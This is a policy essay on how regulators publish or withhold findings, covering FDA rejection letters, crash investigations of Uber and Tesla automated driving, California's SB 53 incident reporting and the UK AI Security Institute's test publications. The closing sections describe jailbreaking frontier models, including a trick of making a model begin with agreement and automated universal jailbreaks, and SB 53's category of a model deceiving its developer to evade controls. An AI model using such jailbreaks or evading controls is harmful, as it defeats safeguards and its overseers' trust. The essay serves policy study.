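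The FDA made a larger change in September 2025, when it released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It promised to post future letters promptly after sending them. Staff would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but not the company's name.

Companies had no chance to object before the FDA published their rejection letters. Capricor Therapeutics, whose cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy was rejected, complained that it got no warning of publication and that the agency had misread its data, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. By contrast, the US tax authority must show a taxpayer the proposed public version of its legal advice on their case.

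On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of a drug company that it did not name. The petition argued that the FDA's releases of rejection letters broke FOIA, the Trade Secrets Act and the agency's own regulations. It asked the FDA to give companies the same notice they already get when someone requests their data under FOIA. According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), the firm had examined 127 letters about unapproved applications. At least 36 revealed an application that the company had never made public, and the firm found that the FDA had left substantive deficiencies unredacted in almost half of the 127.

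The 36 undisclosed applications are surprising because the FDA found that companies announced nearly every application filed in 2016. This may be because the companies behind rejected applications are smaller or more secretive than most. The firm also did its count for a client who wanted the releases stopped. Even so, the petition identifies a real conflict with the regulation. Ulrich and Lurie, who want the letters published, also concluded that the FDA should change its rules to clearly authorise publication.

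The FDA had said that published letters would help developers avoid dead ends. The firm's policy argument in the petition was that this would let rivals profit from lessons that one company had paid for. Both sides agree that the letters contain useful lessons. Kroetsch (2026), in *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, argues that the advice in them could speed up drug development and prevent failed trials. If the letters stay secret, a second company may repeat a trial design that the FDA has already found inadequate and enroll patients in a study that is unlikely to succeed. A company keeps its patents when rivals learn why its trial failed, though it loses a head start on the next one.

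The FDA stopped posting new letters in April, confirmed the pause in early July, and published 14 more on 10 July, according to Fierce Biotech. The software vendor IntuitionLabs counted 458 letters in the FDA's database by mid-August. The agency planned to propose a rule in October that would "clarify and expand the discretion" of the commissioner to release letters, according to RAPS. Makary, who had left in May, had also asked Congress for explicit legal authority. In early October the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) again committed the agency to openness about its decisions. But on 12 November *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases seemed to have stopped again.

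No company had sued over the policy by late April 2026. Dickos and Butler point out that advance notice would make a lawsuit easier, because a company could ask a judge to block a letter before the FDA posted it, but that a company would struggle to keep an application secret through a public lawsuit. Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warns that investors may compare a company's statements with the FDA's letter and cite any discrepancy in court. This risk is a benefit of publication if the company misled its investors.

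### Effects by late 2026

Investment analysts think drug companies now say more about their rejections. Ritu Baral, of the investment bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace that before the FDA began publishing rejection letters, one company kept insisting it did not know what the agency wanted. Baral later obtained the company's rejection letter and the minutes of its meetings with the FDA, and found that the agency had been clear and consistent. In February 2026 Disc Medicine published its rejection letter when it announced the rejection, and its chief executive welcomed the FDA's policy of publishing such letters.

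This evidence is thin, since Baral knew of no quantitative study and investors have an obvious interest in more information. Anyone could now easily run a proper test by repeating the 2015 comparison on letters from after September 2025, because both the letters and the press releases are public.

There is even less evidence on whether the letters have become less frank. The consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace to expect companies and the FDA to write differently once they know the public will be reading. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that publication was unlawful, and RAPS's *Expert* reported a concern that it could hinder discussion between the agency and companies. Minutes of their meetings remain private unless the agency approves the drug, so officials can still speak freely in meetings and might move their more awkward advice there from the letters.

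### How Europe publishes refusals

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, publishes assessment reports on medicines it recommends and those it rejects. If a company withdraws its application before a decision, the EMA usually publishes the assessment as it then stood, or at least a set of questions and answers. The FDA has no equivalent, according to *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026).

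The FDA publishes the letter it sent to the company, with passages blacked out, while the EMA writes its report as a connected account for outside readers. A patient would learn more from the EMA report, but the FDA letter gives a rival developer or a historian better evidence of what officials told the company.

Craven describes proposals by Gabriela Lenarczyk and other legal scholars that would bring the FDA closer to European practice. The FDA would commit to a deadline for posting each letter and add a short neutral summary where redactions make the letter unreadable. It could also adopt the EMA's rule that a company must justify each redaction it wants, while the agency makes the final decision. This would answer the petition's complaint about notice.

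In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a presumption that clinical trial reports submitted to the EMA are confidential as a whole. A company must show how releasing specific passages would harm it, whereas the Commission can rely on a general presumption of harm when it withholds its investigation files.

The FDA asked companies to volunteer trial reports for publication. It hoped for nine, received one, and ended the experiment in 2020. By April 2021, the EMA had released clinical data on 147 products and Health Canada on 73. But Health Canada is much less open about failed applications. When companies withdrew applications after Health Canada found serious deficiencies in the data, it usually gave few or no details, according to *New drug submissions in Canada*.

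More disclosure does not always change what outsiders conclude. *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency* compared EMA documents on 17 trials of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production with what was already public. Of the 180 results, 71% were already available elsewhere. Many of those differed from the EMA's version, but the differences had little effect on the combined estimates. Disclosure made a much bigger difference in the antidepressant study, so the value of releasing the files depends heavily on how much companies have left out.

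### Reviews that other regulators reuse

A regulator that relies on another's review can avoid assessing the whole drug again. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority sets a target of 270 working days for a full review and 60 for a drug that at least two trusted foreign agencies have approved. Australia's regulator allows 255 working days for a standard review and 120 on its fastest route for drugs that a comparable agency has already approved. These are deadlines, and how much sooner patients get a drug also depends on how soon the company applies in each country.

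The savings mostly come from reviews that the public cannot read. Both countries ask the company for the foreign agency's full, unredacted reports. Published versions omit passages on manufacturing, impurities and quality controls, which the second regulator needs to check that the company will sell the same product locally. Agencies also exchange reviews under confidentiality agreements. Drug regulation therefore supports the claim that sharing an analysis prevents duplicated work, but it is only weak evidence for publishing the analysis for that purpose.

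Published reviews probably matter more to regulators outside those arrangements, and to the doctors and researchers in their countries. *Assessment of compliance with good review practices by medicine assessors* reports that few African regulators publish their own assessment reports, and that Tanzania's was the first.

### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA also regulates medical devices, and by 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 that use AI. Most help doctors read medical images. Nearly all reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The public document for these devices is usually a summary written by the company. For new types of device, the FDA publishes its own account of the decision.

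Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The company might report in its summary that the software caught 90% of strokes in a few hundred test scans. A hospital would also need to know whether the test included patients like its own, scans from the machines it uses, and small strokes as well as obvious ones.

Most companies leave out this kind of information. Lin and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. About 95% gave no demographic information, more than half did not give the size of the training sample, and nearly half did not describe the study design. Fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on 17 kinds of information and found an average score of 3.3.

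These studies measure what companies published, and the FDA may have seen much more. Researchers cannot tell from a thin summary whether the evidence was weak or the company left it out. With a drug, they could look for the answer in the staff reviews. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance encouraging companies to describe their AI models more fully in the summaries, but companies do not have to follow such guidance.

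Rejected devices are even harder to study. A 1976 law requires the FDA to publish a summary of the safety and effectiveness data when it approves or denies an application for the riskiest devices. But Ulrich and Lurie found no formal denials on its website since 2022. The agency instead sends "not approvable" letters, which do not count as denials, and does not publish them. Other developers therefore cannot learn from these failures. A duty to publish formal decisions has little effect if officials can reach the same result informally.

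### Government tests in AI developers' own documents

Developers of frontier models usually publish a long document, often called a system card, when they release a model. Some of these documents describe what government testers found, typically in a few paragraphs. Readers are in much the same position as investors in drug companies before 2025, because the company chooses what to disclose and few outsiders can see the testers' full report.

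The 2015 study gives reason to expect that AI developers will omit findings, although they may be more forthcoming than drug companies were. Lurie and colleagues could measure the omissions only because they worked for the agency and had the letters. Staff at AISI or CAISI could likewise count how many findings from their own reports appear in developers' system cards. They could publish the percentages without releasing any unredacted report or revealing any single result, and this would show whether system cards are an adequate substitute for the reports.

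A drug company can rely on patents after its data become public, whereas AI developers depend more on keeping their methods secret. That is a reason to redact details of how a company trained or configured a model. It is a weaker reason to withhold a finding that the model helped testers with a dangerous task, because the testers produced that finding themselves and it need not reveal how the model works. A stronger reason to withhold such a finding is that it might help an attacker, which is seldom a concern with a failed drug trial.

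AI models also change much faster than drugs. The FDA normally takes six to ten months to review a new drug after accepting the application, and the drug may then stay on sale for decades. An AI developer may replace its model before testers agree on the redactions.

Unlike the FDA, AISI and CAISI cannot require a company to submit anything, and they make no approval decision that would trigger publication. The testing agreement would have to specify, before either side knows the results, what they will publish. The FDA released its rejection letters first and looked for a legal basis afterwards, and companies could not predict from month to month whether it would publish theirs.

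## Crash investigations of automated driving, and the use of findings in court

Drug companies feared that investors would quote the FDA's rejection letters in court. Car makers face a larger risk, because a published finding about a fatal crash may help the victim's family win damages. Two US agencies investigate crashes involving automated driving, sometimes the same ones, but Congress barred only one agency's conclusions from use in such lawsuits.

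The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, but it can't order a recall or fine a company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can do both. Both agencies publish long analyses of named companies' products.

### What the law keeps out of court

Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a Board report in a lawsuit for damages "resulting from a matter mentioned in the report". Under the implementing regulation, eCFR's *Definitions*, this makes a "Board accident report", which contains the Board's own determinations, including the probable cause, inadmissible. The rule does not cover a "factual accident report", which contains the results of an investigator's work, and the Board does not object if lawyers use one. In a major investigation, reports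 by the heads of the specialist teams also count as factual.

Judges have given two reasons for the rule. Congress wanted the Board to write freely about how to prevent future accidents, without worrying about how its words would affect a trial. Congress also wanted to remove the incentive for companies and victims to influence what the Board writes.

Courts apply the rule strictly. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which the judge excluded a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it. An expert who agrees with the Board must therefore reach the same conclusion independently. Publication is supposed to prevent this duplicated work, which the injured person usually pays for.

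### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its conclusions 20 months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

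The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software then switched repeatedly between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions. Without them it could not detect that she was crossing the road, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

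The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When that second ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard merely to soften a crash, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

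Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real car might have done worse.

The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's control tablet. Phone records showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the tablet had recorded no interaction near the time of the crash. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber, which had no safety division or formal safety plan, had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, and rarely checked the video of what operators were doing. The Board cited Arizona's weak oversight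 of testing as another factor.

Uber changed the most. It made the software keep an object's history when the classification changed, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, turned Volvo's systems back on, and put a second operator in each car. The company told investigators that the new software would have braked for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). The investigation was partly responsible for these changes, but publishing its conclusions had little to do with them, because Uber made them before the Board adopted its report. Uber would have had strong reasons to act after a death in any case.

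Public bodies did less. The city of Tempe removed a decorative brick path that had looked like a crossing. The Board criticised Arizona for still having no process for approving tests. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and asked in a December 2019 letter for an answer within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied in time. Fifteen months later it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated systems, which gives it information only after a crash has happened.

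The Board's investigators wrote a separate 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report* on Uber's system in the Tempe crash. In a suit for damages, a lawyer could have shown that report to a jury, but could not have mentioned that the Board thought Uber's safety culture was inadequate. No court had to apply this distinction, because Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. The bar covers only suits for damages, so it would not have applied in the criminal case against the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

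### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, and the driver must supervise it constantly. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autopilot had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the inquiry to a fuller investigation (EA22-002), which covered about two million cars.

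NHTSA staff reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The *ODI Resume* (2024), the three-page public document that closed the investigation, sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to. In 145, the car lost traction, for example on a wet road, and in 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the steering function. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it did for them, and called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

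NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a longer paper released on the same day, contains more that outsiders can check. Staff could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for at least ten in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents where staff examined the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Staff described Autopilot as an "industry outlier" compared with rival systems and said its name encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

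The longer paper also discloses that the crashes staff set aside included 75, one of them fatal, that involved a test version of Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving software. The closing document leaves these out. The agency also explained a weakness in its data. Tesla generally learns of a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve airbags, so nobody knows how often cars using Autopilot crash.

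On 12 December 2023, after several conversations with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot by sending them a software update with stronger warnings. Tesla accepted that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" but wrote that it disagreed with the agency's analysis. When NHTSA closed its investigation, EA22-002, in April 2024, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA staff had already identified 20 relevant crashes in updated cars. They also objected that drivers had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it.

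The public can read much of the investigation file, including the questions that NHTSA sent Tesla in 2022. Tesla's answers are harder to obtain, and NHTSA's index of the file lists a memo about a request to keep one response confidential. The agency also redacts parts of the crash reports required by its 2021 order when a company claims they are confidential business information. In Tesla's reports, the redactions have included the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the driver was using the system in the conditions it was designed for. Researchers can still count the crashes, but without the software version they cannot tell whether a particular update made them rarer.

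### How the findings figured in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in a Florida state court. Tesla moved the case to federal court, which combined it with a similar suit that Angulo had filed there. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers.

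The plaintiffs wanted the jury to hear about earlier crashes, to show that Tesla already knew of the danger. One killed Joshua Brown in Florida in 2016. The NTSB investigated and concluded that Autopilot's design had let Brown disengage from driving for too long, which was close to the plaintiffs' case.

Judge Beth Bloom let the plaintiffs describe Brown's crash and two others, and use the investigators' factual reports. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) excluded the Board's reports and recommendations. The plaintiffs objected that the statute protects a report only in a lawsuit over the accident it describes. Bloom disagreed in her *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025), reasoning that a "matter" mentioned in a report could be a design defect as well as an accident. She also refused the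 plaintiffs' request to use only the factual passages of the Brown report. As a result, they could not tell the jury that a federal safety board had reached much the same view as theirs.

No statute bars NHTSA's work from evidence, so Judge Bloom applied the ordinary rules. She first excluded the 211 frontal crashes because the plaintiffs had not given the models, the dates or the changes to Autopilot's design. NHTSA's public tables group crashes by type and period, so the plaintiffs could not have taken those details from them. A week later, during the trial, Bloom partly reversed her ruling and let the plaintiffs use the crashes that had happened before April 2019, but only to show that Tesla had notice of the problem.

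NHTSA's published conclusions were important to that change. The judge relied on the agency's finding that the defect existed regardless of model, year or software version, and on Tesla's recall, which also covered every version. Without a published analysis, the plaintiffs could have demanded Tesla's crash records, but they would have had to show themselves that the crashes had a common cause.

Tesla's own recall report raised a separate problem. Evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. Bloom had said earlier in the case that the report was probably evidence of this kind, but in her *Order Denying Motion to Strike* she noted that she had not yet ruled on it.

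In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Notice mattered most to the punitive award. Before the trial, Bloom had let the punitive claim go to the jury because there was enough evidence that Tesla knew of dangers in its system, according to Bolado's *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash* (2025). NHTSA's findings may therefore have supported the largest part of the award, but they were only some of the evidence, and jurors do not give reasons.

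Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still listed as pending after supporters filed briefs in July 2026. The three states' attorneys general asked the court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business-friendly law, argued that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the verdict would force car makers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. NHTSA's comparison with rival systems is an obvious reply to the coalition's argument, but Bloom's order admitted only the passages about the 211 crashes.

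### Four kinds of litigation exposure

Officials who cite litigation risk as a reason not to publish may mean any of four things, and section 1154(b) fully addresses only one.

Injured people may sue the company, as in Benavides, but the bar on using NTSB reports in damages suits applies to both sides. In July 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a family's home in Texas had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If the Board adopts that finding in its final report, Tesla will not be able to use the report to defend itself against a claim for damages.

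Someone may sue the agency over its findings or actions, as OpenAI did to get its Italian fine overturned. The bar on using the Board's findings in other proceedings reduces this risk indirectly. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit refused to review the Board's account of a plane crash, which the dead pilot's father disputed. The judges noted that the law forbids other proceedings from relying on the Board's determinations, so the findings had no legal effect for a court to set aside. A regulator that orders a recall can't avoid review in this way, because the order binds the company. Tesla's recall was voluntary, so the company had no order to challenge.

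The company may claim that publication would reveal its secrets. Section 1154(b) doesn't address that objection, because it limits how a report is used after release. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the parts of Tesla's crash reports that the agency had blacked out, and in June 2025 Tesla asked the judge to keep them confidential, arguing that competitors could use them to judge each version of its software. The Board relies on a different provision, which lets it disclose trade secrets to protect health and safety after notifying the company and hearing its comments. A similar rule could be more useful to an AI testing body than a bar on using its reports as evidence, since companies have so far objected mainly to disclosure.

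Finally, others may quote the agency's words for their own purposes. When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017, it wrote that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company introduced automatic steering. Tesla cited the figure for more than a year, until the agency said it had not assessed how effective the feature was. Quality Control Systems, a small consultancy, sued under FOIA for the data behind the figure. It reported in 2019 that most of the cars lacked usable mileage records and that the crash rate had gone up among those with complete records. Publication embarrassed the agency, but it also allowed an outsider to find the error, which would otherwise have remained an official finding.

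Careful wording protects an agency better than secrecy does. When NHTSA closed a later inquiry into Teslas that braked for no reason, it wrote that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed, and that it might act again. The agency can then reopen the question without contradicting itself, and a company has less to quote in its defence. The NTSB also limits what its staff may say in court, partly to stop lawyers from seeking its employees' opinions, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011). Neither measure affects legal privilege, which an agency can lose by publishing its lawyers' advice.

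### Incident reports about frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include injuries or deaths that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

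The public cannot request these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act. The exemption also covers the summaries that large developers send to the state about the risks of using their models internally. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report that combines incidents and removes names. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

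California's arrangement under SB 53 is almost the reverse of the NTSB's. Anyone may read the Board's conclusions, but section 1154(b) stops injured people from using them to win damages. Nobody outside government may request a Californian incident report, but SB 53 has no counterpart to section 1154(b), so a person who sues the developer could ask the court to order the company to hand over its own copy.

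For railways, another section of the U.S. Code bars the use of accident reports in civil suits for damages, whether the reports were filed by railway companies or made by the transport secretary. Congress did not give NHTSA's own reports this protection. The Federal Railroad Administration still publishes data from the companies' reports.

| Document | Can the public read it? | Can a claimant use it in a damages suit? |
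|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigators' factual reports | Yes | Yes |
| NTSB Board reports | Yes | No |
| NHTSA defect investigations | Yes, with redactions | Yes, under the ordinary rules of evidence |
| Railway companies' accident reports | Largely, as published data | No |
| Incident reports under SB 53 | No, only anonymised yearly summaries | Possibly, if a court orders the developer to produce them |

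SB 53 addresses companies' fear of disclosure but not their fear of lawsuits. A developer's lawyers will still check every sentence of an incident report, since a court might one day see it. If California wanted fuller reports, it could adopt the railway rule, which would give companies more reason to write frankly and let the public read the reports. Injured people would lose evidence, though. They would lose less under the NTSB's division between facts and conclusions, but even that could hurt them more in AI cases than in road cases. An independent engineer can examine a wrecked car and its recorded data, whereas few outsiders could reconstruct why a frontier model behaved as it did, even with the developer's logs.

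The yearly summaries will probably teach other developers little. NHTSA's Autopilot analysis was useful because it described the crashes, named the product and explained what its staff had set aside. A summary that combines incidents from a few companies without identifying them can give only the number and general type of incidents. Enough technical detail to help a rival would often identify the developer, as it would in an anonymised legal memo. California could partly solve this by publishing accounts of individual serious incidents once the developer had fixed the fault, much as the NTSB releases its factual reports, though the present exemption does not require officials to do so.

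As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to file most reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise developers and publish annual reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Both states' general records laws protect trade secrets, so a request for a full incident report or audit would at best produce a heavily redacted copy. The public could still learn more from the audits than from incident reports, because an outside auditor will write them and they will cover years in which nothing went wrong. Their value will depend on whether the auditor or the developer decides what to redact.

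## What the UK AI Security Institute publishes and withholds

Developers voluntarily let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models, and AISI chooses what to publish. California, by contrast, requires AI developers to report serious incidents and keeps the reports from the public. Between 2024 and 2026, AISI went from publishing results for five unnamed models to publishing critical findings about named ones, but it kept many of its test questions and attack methods private.

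### The policy and the first results

AISI set out its policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024, three months after its launch. It said it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the test questions could, for example, train its model to answer them. AISI promised to publish a "select portion" of its results and to restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The word "sensitive" is broad enough to give AISI wide discretion over what it withholds. AISI added that it did not aim to declare any system safe and was not responsible for developers' decisions to release their models.

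In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), the institute's chair said that staff had tested one frontier model before its release, but did not name the model or give the results.

On the same day, AISI (2024) published its first results. It had tested five publicly available language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver hacks into a practice system to find hidden text. The best models solved more than half of the 83 challenges aimed at high-school students but struggled with the 12 aimed at university students. On more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology, most models did about as well as human experts, who had web access and up to an hour for each question. Two models also tried software tasks that could take an expert more than four hours, and completed none.

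The results on safeguards were the most worrying. When staff attacked four of the models with simple techniques, all four answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. Even without an attack, the Green model complied with up to 28% of AISI's private set of harmful questions.

AISI left out the harmful questions and the wording of its attacks. It explained only that staff had put each question into a prepared prompt or followed a short procedure to write a new prompt. It illustrated the general idea with a simple trick, asking the model to begin its answer with words of agreement. Each developer privately received detailed findings about its own model so that it could make improvements.

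Outsiders could not identify the Green model. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that they also did not know whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

### The joint report on o1

By the end of 2024 AISI was naming the models it tested. It published a joint report with its US counterpart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and another on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The two institutes tested o1 before its release on 5 December and gave OpenAI their initial findings in private (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They ran separate tests and compared o1 with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines scores from the report with those in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the official summary.

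| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks for technical non-experts | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks for people new to cybersecurity work | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models (100% matches the best human improvement) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |
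| Biology research questions | US | Generally comparable | Generally comparable |
| Biology | UK | Not published | Not published |

In the hacking tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that o1 was largely comparable to the older models, although it solved three cryptography challenges that none of them could.

The US institute tested o1 on a public set of hacking challenges and published the model's success rate on each one, so anyone with access to o1 could repeat the test. The UK institute's set contained 47 tasks, 32 of them private. The institute described six of the 47 in a sentence each, and its experts had rated all six at the two lowest skill levels. It also published one sample prompt, which gave the location of the hidden text and asked the model to find it.

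AISI withheld all its biology findings. The institutes wrote only that it was not publishing them "at this time". Seven months earlier, it had published biology scores for the five unnamed models. It may have been more cautious this time because readers would know which model the results described. It may also have asked the model more dangerous questions, since it had said in May that it was working with government experts to assess the capabilities most relevant to national security.

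OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned the government institutes' tests but left out the results, much as drug companies used to leave out the FDA's reasons for rejecting their products. Customers had to wait nearly two weeks after o1's release to see the institutes' results.

### From pooled trends to named models

In December 2025 AISI pooled two years of test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Pooling lets a testing body use confidential work to show how fast the technology is advancing without revealing how any one company's unreleased product performed.

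A published trend can also be checked against later events. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then also exceeded the faster trend. Because AISI had published its estimates, anyone could see that it had twice underestimated the pace of progress.

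AISI tested Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up over earlier models. The model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

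AISI disclosed that its simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, and journalists used this to question Anthropic's suggestion that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* later gathered all the public evidence it could find on the same question. Without an official test, outsiders would have had to rely much more on Anthropic's own claims.

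AISI also published an evaluation of GPT-5.5 and a joint evaluation with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In July 2026 it found that two other Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Judging an information hazard

The 2024 policy lists the kinds of information AISI restricts but does not explain how staff should weigh a particular finding. AISI's choices still show what can be gained or lost by publishing or withholding one.

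Suppose testers find a prompt that makes a chatbot write working code for breaking into a popular home router. They could publish the prompt, the code, the type of attack, or only the fact that the chatbot can write such code.

They would first need to consider who could use each of these. The prompt would help anyone who can copy and paste, while the bare finding would mostly help people who already know enough to ask the right questions. AISI's six sample tasks in the o1 report fit this reasoning because they used techniques that any experienced attacker knows, such as forging a website's security certificate.

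Defenders may also use the detail. US AISI and UK AISI noted that a model that finds software flaws automatically can help attackers and also help developers release more secure products. The router's maker could write a fix within weeks, but defences against a new pathogen take much longer to build. This difference could explain why AISI published its cyber scores for o1 and withheld its biology results, although AISI did not give that reason.

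The decision to publish a detail also depends on how much it adds to what is already public. If older chatbots can write the same code, an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a new one can too. The o1 report was an easy case for publication because the model was roughly as capable as others that had been on sale for months.

Mythos Preview was a harder case because it was clearly better at hacking than its predecessors. But Anthropic had already announced this and had launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. It had also limited access to the model, so an attacker who read AISI's scores could not simply sign up to use it. The hardest case would be a model that anyone could use, with a large jump in ability that its developer had not disclosed. The public would then have the strongest claim to know about the jump, but attackers would also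 have the most to gain from learning of it.

Whether the developer has fixed the flaw also matters. Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately, wait for a repair and then publish. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, explored how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. A router maker can close a particular hole, but after a chatbot's developer blocks one prompt, a slightly different wording may still work, so staff can rarely be sure that publication is safe.

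Developers cannot recall copies of a model once people have downloaded its weights, but AISI has still published weaknesses that affect such models. In October 2026 it reported on filtering dangerous material out of the training data for a model that works with proteins. The filtering was effective, but further training might undo its effect. Developers need to know this before they release a model, and the general finding gives an attacker little practical help. AISI has also published attack research. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, and said it worked against the best-defended systems.

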